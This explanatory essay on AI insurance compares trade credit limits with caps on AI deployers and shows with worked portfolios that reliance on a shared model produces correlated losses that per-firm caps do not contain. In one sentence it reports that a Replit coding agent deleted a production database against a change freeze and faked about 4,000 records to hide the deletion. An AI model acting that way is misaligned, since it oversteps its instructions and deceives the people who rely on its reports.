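# Trade credit limits as a model for insuring AI deployers, and why they fail when deployers share a model

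## The idea of capping an insurer's exposure to each AI deployer

Trade credit insurance protects a seller against customers who do not pay. For example, if a manufacturer ships goods on 60 days' credit and the customer goes bankrupt on day 40, the insurer pays most of the unpaid invoice. Insurers control their losses by setting a credit limit, which is the most they will cover of any one named customer's debt, and by charging a premium based on the average risk of a whole portfolio of customers.

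An insurer could use the same tools for a newer problem, covering firms that run parts of their business on artificial intelligence. It could cap its loss on each firm and charge them all a price based on the group's average. But many of these firms rely on the same few AI models, so they can fail together even if the insurer caps its loss on each one.

A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its products or operations. A provider develops an AI model and supplies it to deployers, and a shared model is one that several insured deployers depend on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to build an AI insurance market, gives JP Morgan Chase, the health group Kaiser Permanente and the law firm Orrick as examples of deployers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of providers. Software companies such as Harvey build a product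 on a provider's model and sell it to deployers, so a law firm can depend on a model without having a contract with its provider.

### From a faulty answer to an insurance claim

In 2022 Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline had to honour the made-up discount because it was legally liable for what its chatbot told the customer.

Suppose the same thing happens to a deployer that has liability insurance and uses a provider's model. The deployer's software passes a customer's question to the model, which returns a fluent but wrong answer. The customer acts on the answer, loses money and demands compensation from the deployer, the only firm the customer has dealt with. If the deployer settles or loses in court, it claims on its policy. The insurer checks that the policy covers the claim, subtracts the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the policyholder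 bears) and pays the rest up to the policy's limit.

Nobody handling that claim needs to record the model's name, and the file will probably read as an ordinary professional liability claim. The insurer Chubb tells its customers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that a payroll fraud carried out with a cloned voice is still a crime loss. Rosanes (2026) reports a similar warning from Allianz Commercial in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*. Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was under "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. So an insurer can know each of its deployers well and still have little idea which of them share a model.

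Deployers want to insure against first-party loss as well as liability. First-party loss is damage to the deployer's own data, systems or business, and it can occur without any outside claimant. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked some 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

Chubb also points out that AI systems repeat their behaviour at scale, so one error can turn up in thousands of decisions before anyone notices. A cap on the insurer's total exposure to a deployer, rather than on each claim or policy, limits the combined loss from those repeated errors.

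### Independence, accumulation and reinsurance

If an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a fire that costs $100,000, it expects ten fires and $1 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average) is about $315,000, or 31% of expected claims. With 100,000 such shops, the insurer expects $100 million in claims, with a standard deviation of about $3.1 million, or 3%. The relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so an insurer can charge each shop a little over $1,000 and hold a modest reserve against bad years.

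If the first thousand shops were all on a single wooden street, the average number of fires a year could stay the same. But instead of ten fires a year, there might be none for decades and then a thousand in one night. That night would bankrupt the insurer, even though the premium was right on average.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI losses insurers say they will cover, includes loss independence among its six conditions of insurability, which it condenses from eight criteria that date from 1982. Another condition is that the maximum possible loss is bounded. A cap on each policyholder limits the size of each loss, but it does not change how dependent the losses are on one another.

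Accumulation is insurers' term for the build-up of exposure, across many policies, to one possible cause of loss. The standard example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. They led to property, life, aviation, business interruption, liability and workers' compensation claims all at once, according to an article from City St George's, a university in London. An insurer could have managed each of those lines sensibly and still had all of them exposed to the same buildings. According to the article, the difficulty is how much of such a loss can fall on one insurer, not the industry's total ability to pay.

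Insurers usually deal with a concentrated loss through reinsurance, which is insurance they buy to pass on part of their own losses. It spreads the loss across more balance sheets, often in other countries. Aon estimated global reinsurance capital at $735 billion in the middle of 2025. But a reinsurer takes on risk from many insurers, and if all of them cover firms that use one model, the reinsurer is exposed to the same event through every contract. Leung and colleagues identify this possibility, a failure at a model provider that correlates losses across many insurers, as the one genuinely new problem of insurability in AI.

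### Two tools from trade credit, and who is who

The insurer caps its exposure to each deployer, just as a trade credit insurer sets a limit on a customer after reviewing that customer's finances. It also charges a pooled premium, which is based on the average risk of the group rather than the risk of each member. No one in the insurance literature is known to advocate the full combination, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It is appealing because nobody has good loss statistics for AI, and an insurer that caps its exposure and prices on the average can start selling policies without knowing much about any single deployer.

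However, the parties in trade credit insurance do not correspond exactly to those in liability cover for a deployer. In trade credit, the "buyer" is the policyholder's customer, the firm that owes the money. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Trade credit insurance | Liability insurance for an AI deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | The seller | The deployer |
| Firm whose failure causes the loss | The buyer, a separate firm | The deployer, through the AI system it uses |
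| First to lose money | The seller | A customer or other outsider, who then claims against the deployer |
| Name on the cap | The buyer | The deployer |
| Members of the pool | The buyers | The deployers |
| A cause that could strike many at once | A recession | A defect in a shared model |

In trade credit insurance, the policyholder and the buyer are separate firms, but a deployer with liability cover is both the policyholder and the firm whose risk the insurer caps. When a trade credit insurer lowers the limit on a risky buyer, the seller can ship less to that buyer and keep its cover on all the others. Lowering the cap on a risky deployer reduces the policyholder's own protection, and the policyholder has no cover on other firms to rely on.

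The pool of insured risks also changes. A whole-turnover policy covers all of a seller's eligible credit sales, so the seller brings its good customers along with its bad ones. A deployer brings only its own risk, and it knows more about its safeguards than the insurer does. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give customers financial advice, one with output filters and human oversight and one without. They look alike on an application form, and if both firms pay the same premium, the careful one subsidizes the careless one. If careful firms notice and leave, the average risk of the remaining firms rises, and so must the premium. Insurers call this adverse selection, and Trout and colleagues rate the danger as high for AI agents.

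A further mismatch matters most when deployers share a model. Several insured sellers may supply the same buyer, so a trade credit limit applies to a firm whose collapse could hurt many policyholders at once. A deployer is rarely in that position, but a model provider often is. A cap on each deployer therefore resembles a credit limit but applies to the firm that suffers the loss instead of the firm that causes it.

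### Ten thousand losses at once

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers can bear a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 losses at once. The news summary *AI is too risky to insure* repeats the $400 million figure. Kalinich leads Aon's global work on intangible assets such as data and intellectual property, according to his 2025 *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* to a US Senate subcommittee. Leung and colleagues quote his description of what insurers cannot readily price, which is an upstream provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

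Ten thousand losses of $400 million each would come to $4 trillion, more than five times Aon's estimate of all reinsurance capital, but each loss could be far smaller. At $1 million each, they would come to $10 billion, and an insurer that covered all 10,000 firms with a $1 million cap on each would pay the whole amount without breaching a cap. At $40,000 each, they would come to $400 million, the amount that Kalinich thought bearable in one place. Whether an insurer survives therefore depends on the size of the typical claim and how many of the 10,000 firms it covers, as well as on the number of losses.

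Aon was still giving this warning in November 2026, according to *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026). Brokers such as Aon have an interest in the subject because they earn money by arranging cover.

A common failure is more likely to reach thousands of deployers if many of them share a provider. Trout and colleagues write that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. They cite Tully, Redfern and colleagues' *2025* (2025), a market survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and in a second passage they also cite a catalogue of AI agents. Kalinich is one of their 37 co-authors, so his remark and their report are not independent evidence.

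The survey estimates each provider's share of what enterprises spend on access to language models, not its share of deployments. Tully and colleagues asked 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 which models their AI workloads used, and weighted the answers by the size of each business. Anthropic had 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. In these figures, a bank with an enormous bill counts for far more than a hundred dentists with small ones, although an insurer might hold a policy on each. Trout and colleagues themselves list the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the figures that nobody systematically tracks.

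The concentration has increased, according to newer figures. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published that November, Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending on model access, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a total of 95%. The figures come from a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, as 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Spending shares overstate how much the expensive models are used, though. Open-source models accounted for 4% of spending and 19% of usage, so the three leaders' closed models can have at most 81% of usage.

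Menlo Ventures also invests in Anthropic, so its ranking is worth checking against another source. a16z, a rival investor, surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at about 56%. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that these officers forecast shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google in 2026. The two investors disagree sharply about the ranking, but the same three firms still hold 89% in the forecast, and that total matters more to an insurer worried about accumulation.

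A count of firms would be more useful to an insurer than a count of dollars, and payment records come closer to that count. The financial technology company Ramp tracks what businesses pay for through its cards and invoices. Its data showed 43.5% of US businesses paying Anthropic and 39.7% paying OpenAI in August 2026, according to *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026). The two percentages cannot be added to get a combined share, because many firms may pay both.

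In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of spending and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 11.4%, so a defect confined to one model would reach far fewer deployers than the figures for providers suggest. Trout and colleagues add that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

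Some in insurance doubt that language models create accumulation of this kind. A specialist named Berninger, quoted in Actuarial Review, denies that they "affect a thousand organizations at once". But Berninger was discussing criminals who use AI to attack more often, not deployers who all depend on one supplier. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can spread even among firms with different providers, in research reported by Rosanes (2026) in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. If they are right, market share is a poor guide to accumulation, because two deployers with the same provider may use different models, and two with different providers may still share a weakness.

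## How a trade credit insurer limits each buyer and prices the portfolio

Trade credit insurers have long had to manage losses that affect several policyholders at once, because policyholders often sell to the same customers. The insurers' most common product is the whole-turnover policy, according to *MDBs*, an article from the trade finance publisher Trade Treasury Payments.

The trade credit insurance market is large and its prices are low. The International Credit Insurance & Surety Association (ICISA) estimates that insurers covered about €9.25 trillion of sales in 2024, or 15% of world trade, for about €16 billion in premiums. *Credit insurance covers €9.58trn in trade as insolvencies rise* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a newer ICISA figure of €9.58 trillion, or 14% of world trade.

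The 2024 estimates imply an average price of 0.17% of insured sales. At that price, one unpaid debt of €10,000 uses up the premium on more than €5 million of sales, even if the insurer pays only 90% of the debt. The insurer therefore has to be careful about which buyers it covers and for how much.

### How the insurer sets a limit and changes it

A furniture manufacturer that sells €50 million of goods a year on 60 days' credit might buy a whole-turnover policy at 0.2% of sales, or €100,000 a year. The insurer underwrites at two levels, as Trade Treasury Payments explains in a guide to credit limits. It first decides whether to offer the manufacturer a policy. Once the policy is in place, it assesses the manufacturer's customers one by one.

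Suppose one customer, a chain of shops, will owe the manufacturer up to €500,000 at a time, so the manufacturer asks the insurer for a limit of that amount. An underwriter studies the chain's accounts, payment history, court and bankruptcy records and credit ratings, along with the outlook for its industry and country. *What is underwriting in credit insurance?* (2025), a guide from the large credit insurer Atradius, describes these sources. Underwriters commonly summarize the results as a grade that represents the buyer's chance of failing within a year. The insurer then approves the €500,000, offers less or refuses.

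The insurer may know more about the chain than the manufacturer does, because other policyholders supply the same chain and report when it pays late. According to Atradius, a struggling buyer generally keeps paying its important suppliers on time for longer than its minor ones. So the insurer can learn from late payments to a small packaging firm that the chain may be in trouble, even while the chain still pays the manufacturer on time.

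Checking every small customer this way would cost more than the cover is worth. Many policies therefore let the seller set modest limits itself, perhaps up to €20,000, as long as it follows agreed rules, such as having a recent credit report on the buyer or a record of prompt payment. Insurers call these discretionary limits, and they may not learn a buyer's name until that buyer fails to pay.

The insurer also leaves part of every loss with the seller. In this example, it covers 90% of the debt within the limit. If the chain goes bankrupt owing €600,000, the insurer pays its maximum of €450,000. The manufacturer bears the other €50,000 of the insured debt and all of the €100,000 above the limit. A seller with €150,000 of its own money at stake has a reason to chase late payers and consider doubtful orders carefully.

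The policy as a whole also has a ceiling, which insurers often set as a multiple of the premium. At 30 times the premium, this policy would pay no more than €3 million a year. Six customers could fail at the full €500,000 limit without reaching the ceiling, but a seventh would take claims to €3.15 million, and the manufacturer would bear the €150,000 above the ceiling.

After setting the limit, the insurer keeps monitoring the chain. Atradius lists a sudden increase in orders among the possible signs of distress, since a firm that has run out of cash may try to build up stock on credit. The manufacturer must report overdue invoices promptly, or it may lose its right to claim.

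If the chain's prospects worsen, the insurer can cut the limit to €200,000 or withdraw it. The change normally applies only to future sales, so the insurer still covers goods shipped under the old limit. The chain has 60 days to pay for those goods, so the insurer's exposure shrinks quickly if the chain survives that long. The manufacturer can keep shipping more than the new limit allows, but the excess is uninsured.

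Few other insurers can reduce their exposure to a risk in the middle of a policy year. Being able to do so makes a generous limit safer to offer, because the insurer does not have to be right about the chain for a whole year. But cutting limits works best against trouble that develops slowly and at one buyer. A fraud discovered overnight leaves no time for a cut. And when insurers cut limits on many buyers together, as they did in the recession of 2008 and 2009, sellers lose cover when they most want it.

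### Adding up one buyer's debts to forty sellers

The manufacturer is unlikely to be the chain's only insured supplier. Suppose 40 of the insurer's policyholders each request a €500,000 limit on the chain, for a total of €20 million. Each request is reasonable for the seller's size, and an underwriter who saw them separately might approve them all.

The insurer has capped its total limits on the chain at €15 million, based on the chain's grade and the insurer's own finances. It could offer each seller €375,000, or approve 30 requests in full and refuse the last ten. It could also favour its oldest clients, or the sellers whose other customers are safest. However it divides the €15 million, the most it can lose at 90% cover is €13.5 million, instead of the €18 million it could have lost by approving every request.

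Even €13.5 million is a lot for one buyer. If each of the 40 sellers pays a premium of €100,000, the insurer collects €4 million a year from them, so the chain's collapse would cost it more than three years of their premiums. The €3 million ceiling on what each seller can claim would not reduce that loss, because no seller's claim would come close to it. Only the total cover on the buyer limits what a single bankruptcy can cost the insurer.

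The same total has to include other firms in the chain's corporate group. If the chain owns a warehouse company and an online shop, the three firms may share a bank account or guarantee one another's loans, in which case they are likely to fail together, even though a supplier to the online shop might think of it as a separate customer. The insurer could put €10 million of its €15 million on the chain, €3 million on the online shop and €2 million on the warehouse company. The insurer needs up-to-date records of who owns whom, because a takeover can combine two buyers it used to count separately.

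Discretionary limits make the total harder to know. If 200 other sellers each allow the chain €20,000 under their own rules, the insurer has up to another €4 million of exposure that does not appear in the requests it approved. Most buyers owe less than their limits on a typical day, so adding up limits usually overstates the loss. Counting only the average debt can understate it, though, because a failing buyer that orders more than usual can owe far more than its average.

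An insurer that treated an AI model as the buyer would need the same kind of running total. Trade credit insurers can keep one because nearly every invoice names the firm that owes the money.

An insurer can keep such a total only if it controls who issues cover in its name. That control came into dispute after the collapse of Greensill, a firm that financed trade debts. The Federal Court judgment *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited (Expert Report)* (Thawley, 2026) explains that funds run by Credit Suisse bought notes backed by these debts, and that an agency called BCC issued policies against non-payment by the debtors on behalf of Insurance Australia Limited. The insurer denies that the policies were valid or that BCC had authority to issue them, according to the judgment. With notes and several companies between an investor and a debtor, an insurer can easily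 lose track of how much it covers on each debtor. In June or July 2020, a company in the Tokio Marine group, which owned BCC, learned of an underwriting incident involving BCC's head of trade credit, according to Insurance Business' *Federal Court keeps Greensill trade credit database copy confidential in privilege ruling*. That July, BCC said it did not intend to renew Greensill's policies, according to Global Trade Review's *Greensill collapse rooted in insurance dispute, court documents show* (2021). On March 1, 2021, a court refused to make Insurance Australia renew two policies that, according to Greensill, supported $4.6 billion of working capital (Dyson, 2021). Greensill collapsed that month. In its *Greensill Litigation Update* (2026), the insurer's parent company, IAG, announced a settlement in May with Greensill's bank, whose claims had a face value of about A$4 billion. In September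 the insurers also settled the Credit Suisse funds' A$2.8 billion claim, according to *Insurers avert Credit Suisse’s giant Greensill claim* (Atkins, 2026). The parties did not disclose either sum, and IAG expected no material effect on its results after recoveries from reinsurers and others.

### Evidence from 294,272 insured trade connections

Insurers rarely let outsiders see their claims records, so there is little public evidence on how much shared buyers matter. The best evidence is in *Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (Yoo, Tseung and Fung, 2025), which uses records from the dominant domestic credit insurer in an unnamed Asian country. The records cover 294,272 insured trade connections, each linking one seller to one buyer under one policy. The policies began between 2015 and 2020, and the data include claims until June 2023.

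Yoo and colleagues say that about 2.5% of connections led to a claim, although their counts (6,717 claims) give 2.3%. Many of the connections lead to the same buyers. At one point in 2020, one buyer had 95 insured connections, so its failure could have produced 95 claims.

The researchers built a statistical model that predicts the chance of a claim on each connection from facts the insurer can observe, such as a firm's age, size and industry. The model also estimates a hidden score for each buyer, seller and policy to capture risks that those facts miss. All connections to the same buyer share one buyer score, so the model can detect whether claims cluster around buyers.

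Claims depend strongly on the buyer. According to the model's coefficients, a buyer whose hidden score is one standard deviation worse than average has about 80 times the average buyer's odds of causing a claim. The same difference in score multiplies the odds by 2.6 for a seller and 3.7 for a policy. Yoo and colleagues also calculated how closely claims on one connection moved with those on neighbouring connections, and found a high correlation only where the two had the same buyer.

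This supports the practice of adding up limits by buyer. A seller's carelessness also matters, but much less than which firm owes the money. Other things being equal, buyers with more insured suppliers were also more likely to cause a claim. The researchers suggest that suppliers who regard a buyer as risky all seek insurance against its nonpayment. If so, an insurer's largest totals would tend to build up on its worse buyers.

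But the study cannot show that buyers fail independently, because its model assumes that the hidden scores of different firms are unrelated. The model also leaves out any effect for the calendar year, because the data cover only a few years. Two buyers in different supply chains could therefore have no link in the model, even if the same recession would ruin both.

The six years were also calm for this insurer. The share of connections with a claim ranged only from 2.1% for policies that began in 2020 to 2.5% for those that began in 2018. An insurer can learn a lot from such data about which buyers are risky, but very little about how many of them might fail together, because the data include no bad year.

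### How the insurer builds the premium rate

The furniture manufacturer's 0.2% rate has to cover expected claims, the insurer's running costs and the capital it holds for bad years. The calculation starts with what customers owe at any moment, not with annual sales. With €50 million of annual sales and 60-day terms, they owe about €8.2 million on an average day.

Suppose 0.6% of this debt belongs to customers who fail in a given year. The manufacturer then loses about €49,000 a year on average. The insurer covers 90% of that, or €44,000, and recovers a tenth of what it pays from the bankrupt customers' remaining assets. Its expected cost is therefore about €40,000, or 0.08% of sales.

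Running costs might add €35,000 for underwriters, data on buyers, claims staff and the broker's commission. The insurer also needs capital it can lose in a bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. If the policy requires €250,000 of capital and investors expect 10%, the charge is €25,000. The three amounts add up to €100,000.

| Part of the premium | Amount | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
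| Expected claims, after recoveries | €40,000 | 0.08% |
| Running costs | €35,000 | 0.07% |
| Return on capital | €25,000 | 0.05% |
| Total | €100,000 | 0.20% |

These inputs are illustrative, but they imply claims of 40% of premiums, which is close to the industry's figure. ICISA's members collected €9 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid €3.2 billion in claims (ICISA, 2026), or 36% of premiums. The comparison is rough because the members' figures include political risk insurance and some of the claims paid in 2025 arose from policies sold in earlier years.

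That delay can lead an insurer to charge too little. In Yoo and colleagues' data, the insurer had not yet received 1,043 of the 5,569 claims on policies from 2015 to 2019 by the end of 2019. An insurer that counted only the claims it had received would have estimated a claim rate of 1.9% instead of the true 2.3%. If it had based its prices on that estimate, it would have undercharged for expected claims by nearly a fifth.

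The 0.2% rate also depends on the manufacturer insuring all its sales. Suppose it has 100 customers of equal size. Ninety are solid, with a 0.3% chance of failing in a year, and ten are doubtful, with a 3.3% chance. The average is 0.6%, which is the figure used to set the premium. If the manufacturer could choose, it might insure only the ten doubtful customers and save the premium on the rest. The insurer would then collect €10,000, which is 0.2% of the €5 million in sales to those ten, against expected claims of about €22,000.

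A higher rate for selected sales would only worsen this adverse selection. A whole-turnover policy avoids it by bringing the 90 solid customers into the pool. The seller then cannot exploit what it alone knows about its customers, even if the insurer cannot perfectly tell the solid ones from the doubtful ones. The insurer can still refuse or reduce the limits on the worst ten.

There is some evidence of this kind of selection. In the Asian data, connections under policies that covered a single buyer had about 2.5 times the odds of a claim as those under multiple-buyer policies, after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the firms. They suggest adverse selection as a possible cause, which seems the most likely one, because a seller with many customers has little reason to insure just one unless it is worried. But a seller can leave its safest customers out of a multiple-buyer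 policy too, so the data do not measure how much a true whole-turnover policy would help.

The pooled premium is one rate based on the average quality of a seller's customers, so it varies between sellers but not between buyers within a policy. If the manufacturer's customers were all as weak as the doubtful ten, the insurer would charge the manufacturer more.

### Buyers' defaults that move together

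The return on capital is the hardest of the three parts to calculate, because it depends on how large claims could be in a bad year. Two portfolios with the same expected claims may need very different amounts of capital if buyers fail independently in one and together in the other. CreditRisk+, a model that Credit Suisse published in 1997, is one way to calculate the difference. Yoo and colleagues name it as one of the few models that researchers have applied to pricing trade credit insurance.

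In CreditRisk+, each buyer has an average probability of default, and economic conditions push that probability up or down. In a version with one shared factor, a buyer's probability of default in a particular year is

p × (1 − w + w × S)

where p is the buyer's average probability, S is the shared factor and w, a number from 0 to 1, sets how sensitive the buyer is to it. S has an average of 1. If a recession raises S to 2.5, a fully sensitive buyer (w = 1) with an average probability of 2% has a 5% chance of default that year. A buyer with w = 0.5 has a 3.5% chance.

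In the model, buyers fail independently once the year's value of S is known. One buyer's failure doesn't cause another's. Buyers fail together only because the same conditions raise every buyer's probability of failure, just as icy roads cause more accidents without one crash leading to the next.

The model then calculates the possible losses in three steps. First, it draws S from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution whose values are never negative and occasionally very high. For each value of S, it then treats the number of defaults as a Poisson variable, the standard way to model counts of rare, independent events. Finally, it groups the insurer's exposures into size bands and combines them to find the probability of every possible total loss. Credit limits matter at this last step because they determine how much each default can cost.

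If all the buyers are alike and the portfolio is expected to have N defaults a year, the variance of the number of defaults is

N + (N × w × σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of S. The first term comes from the individual bad luck of each buyer. The second comes from the shared factor, and it grows with the square of N, so it dominates in a large portfolio.

The table shows the standard deviation of the number of defaults as a percentage of the expected number, first for independent buyers and then for fully sensitive buyers with σ = 0.5. All buyers have a 2% average probability of default.

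| Buyers | Expected defaults | Spread if buyers are independent | Spread with a shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 22.4% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 7.1% | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% | 50.0% |

As the insurer adds buyers, the spread keeps shrinking if the buyers are independent, but it never falls below 50% if they are exposed to a shared factor.

Even a tiny correlation between each pair of buyers can have this effect. In the example, the correlation between two buyers' defaults is only 0.005, which would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two firms. But 10,000 buyers form about 50 million pairs, and the small correlations add up. Yoo and colleagues' finding that most pairs of connections show minimal correlation would therefore do little to reassure an insurer, even if their model had allowed for recessions.

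The insurer can use the model to find the number of defaults that the portfolio of 10,000 buyers has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year. That number is about 240 if the buyers are independent and about 550 with the shared factor. At €50,000 per default, the insurer expects to pay €10 million a year in both cases, but the shared factor raises the capital it needs on top of that from about €2 million to about €17.5 million. If investors want a 10% annual return on this capital, the yearly charge for it rises from €200,000 to €1.75 million.

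These results depend on σ, which the insurer has to estimate from past years. In the six years of Asian data, the claim rate varied by only about 7% of its average. If an insurer therefore set σ to 0.07, the model's once-in-200-years figure would be about 250 defaults, less than half the figure for σ = 0.5. A longer history that included a severe recession would give a better estimate, but only if future recessions resemble past ones.

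The full model can include several factors, one for each industry or country. If half of the 10,000 buyers depended on one factor and half on a second, independent factor, the spread would fall from 50.5% to 36%. Insurers can also cap their total exposure to an industry or country, which limits the damage from a factor that affects only that group, but a worldwide recession would affect most groups at once.

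Lower limits on individual buyers would not solve the problem. If the insurer halved every limit and each default cost €25,000 instead of €50,000, its expected claims would fall to €5 million and its once-in-200-years loss would fall from €27.5 million to about €13.75 million. Premiums would have to fall too, because sellers would get less cover, and the once-in-200-years loss would still be 2.75 times the expected claims.

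## A worked portfolio of AI deployers, with and without a shared model

Nobody has published the accounts of an insurer that covers hundreds of AI deployers, so this section uses an invented portfolio to show the effect of the two tools. The insurer covers 400 deployers and will pay at most $5 million a year for any one of them, so its limits total $2 billion. Each deployer has a 1% chance of a loss in any year, and we make the pessimistic assumption that every loss reaches the cap.

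### Four hundred independent deployers

The insurer expects four losses a year, or $20 million. If the deployers fail independently, the standard deviation is about two losses, or $10 million. The chance of more than nine losses in a year is 0.78%, and the chance of more than ten is 0.27%. The tail loss, the smallest annual loss that the insurer has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding, is therefore ten losses, or $50 million.

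The two tools work very well on these numbers. The insurer offers up to $2 billion of cover and needs only $50 million to pay every claim in all but one year in 200.

Some AI losses may behave like this. Leung and colleagues judge that losses are "often independent at the per-deployment level" for risks that insurers already say they cover, such as invented answers and copyright infringement.

### One model behind 240 of them

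Now suppose 240 of the 400 deployers run on the same model. Each year, the model has a 1% chance of failing in a way that causes a full $5 million loss at half of them. The failure might be an update that makes the model give confident wrong answers about tax or drug doses.

The failure hits only half because deployers use the same model differently, though the figure of one half is a guess. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on one model can have very different failure profiles, depending on their safeguards, their instructions to the model and the data they retrieve. A defect that ruins one deployer may never show up at another.

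The shared failure gives each of the 240 deployers a 0.5% chance of a loss. To keep the comparison fair, their separate risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because a deployer that suffers both kinds of loss in one year still collects only $5 million.) Every deployer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay $20 million a year. An underwriter who examined the deployers one at a time would see no difference between the two portfolios.

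A shared failure causes 120 losses at once, which cost $600 million. The 280 deployers that escape it add an average of 2.2 losses from problems of their own. The total exceeds 121 losses in about 65% of failure years and 122 losses in about 38%. A failure year has a 1% chance of occurring, so these are about 0.65% and 0.38% of all years. The tail loss therefore rises to 122 losses, or $610 million, about 12 times what it was.

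The insurer stays within every cap that year, paying no more than $5 million for any deployer, but its losses still add up to nearly a third of its total limits.

### Smaller caps and more deployers

A cautious insurer might respond by halving the cap to $2.5 million and covering 800 deployers instead of 400. Its total limits stay at $2 billion, and 60% of the deployers still use the shared model. The table shows the tail loss for this portfolio and for one that spreads the limits over even more deployers.

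| Deployers | Cap on each | Tail loss if independent | Tail loss with the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $5 million | $50 million | $610 million |
| 800 | $2.5 million | $40 million | $610 million |
| 4,000 | $500,000 | $29 million | $611 million |

The independent tail loss shrinks towards the expected loss of $20 million, but the shared failure costs $600 million every time. That is the $2 billion in total limits, multiplied by the 60% of those limits on the shared model and the 50% of that model's users that the failure hits. The number of deployers is not a factor, so the insurer cannot reduce this cost by recruiting more.

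The same result holds for any uniform portfolio. Let T be the total limits and N the number of deployers, so that each has a limit of T/N. In a year, each deployer has a loss of T/N with probability p and no loss otherwise, so the variance of its loss is (T/N)²p(1 − p).

Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two deployers. The variance of the insurer's total loss is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each of which is ρ times the individual variance:

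Var = (T/N)² × p(1 − p) × [N + N(N − 1)ρ]

This simplifies to

Var = T²p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N approaches zero, so the standard deviation never falls below T√(p(1 − p)ρ), however finely the insurer divides its limits. The two terms in the brackets are about equal when N is 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.001, ρ therefore becomes the larger term at around 1,000 deployers.

In the example, any two deployers on the shared model have a correlation of about 0.25, and all other pairs have none. About 36% of all pairs are on the shared model, so the average correlation is about 0.09. The formula can use this average because every deployer has the same p and limit. It gives a standard deviation of $60 million, compared with $10 million under independence, and a floor of $59 million. The 400 deployers give the insurer about the same variance as 11 independent deployers with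 limits of $182 million each.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive the same floor differently. They assume a common shock with probability q that changes the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁, and prove that the variance of the average claim tends to q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² as the insurer adds customers. The invented insurer expects to pay $14 million in a year without a shared failure and $611 million in a year with one. With q at 1%, the formula again gives a standard deviation of $59 million.

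They also prove that if an insurer's assets are smaller than its expected claims in a shock year, its chance of ruin tends to at least q as it adds customers. An insurer with $500 million would therefore face roughly a 1% chance of ruin every year, whether it covered 400 deployers or 40,000.

### The same result in bank lending

Banks use several models of this problem besides CreditRisk+. In the standard one-factor model, each borrower has a hidden score that combines a factor common to all borrowers with the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold c. If the common factor takes the value y, the probability of default is

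p(y) = Φ((c − √r × y) / √(1 − r))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common factor. In a very large portfolio of equal loans, the borrowers' own luck averages out, and the share of borrowers that default is simply p(y). The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived the resulting distribution of losses, as *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) explains.

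Michael Gordy, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, extended the result to portfolios of unequal loans in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (2002). He proved that if no single loan makes up more than a tiny share of the portfolio, the portfolio's loss converges to its expected value given the common factors. For the AI insurer, the common factor is whether the shared model works this year. A deployer using that model has a 0.5% chance of a loss if the model works and about a 50% chance if it doesn't.

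The bankers' formula, Vasicek's distribution, underestimates this portfolio's tail loss even with the right inputs. With an average loss probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.09, which requires an r of about 0.43, it gives a tail loss of about $400 million, which is $210 million too low. A bell curve with the portfolio's mean and standard deviation gives only $175 million. Vasicek's result is too low because its common factor varies smoothly, like an economy that can be slightly or very weak, whereas the shared model in the example either works or fails.

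Molins and Vives (2018), in *Long range Ising model for credit risk modeling in homogeneous portfolios*, found a similar gap. They compared models of 500 borrowers with a 2% probability of default and a correlation of 0.01 between defaults. In the one-factor model, larger numbers of defaults were steadily less likely. Their own model, adapted from the physics of magnets, had a small second peak at very high numbers of defaults, and a slight increase in correlation could make its tail loss jump. Their borrowers fail collectively rather than because of a common supplier, so the mechanism differs from a model failure. Still, the comparison shows that an insurer can know the average and the correlation exactly and be badly wrong about the tail.

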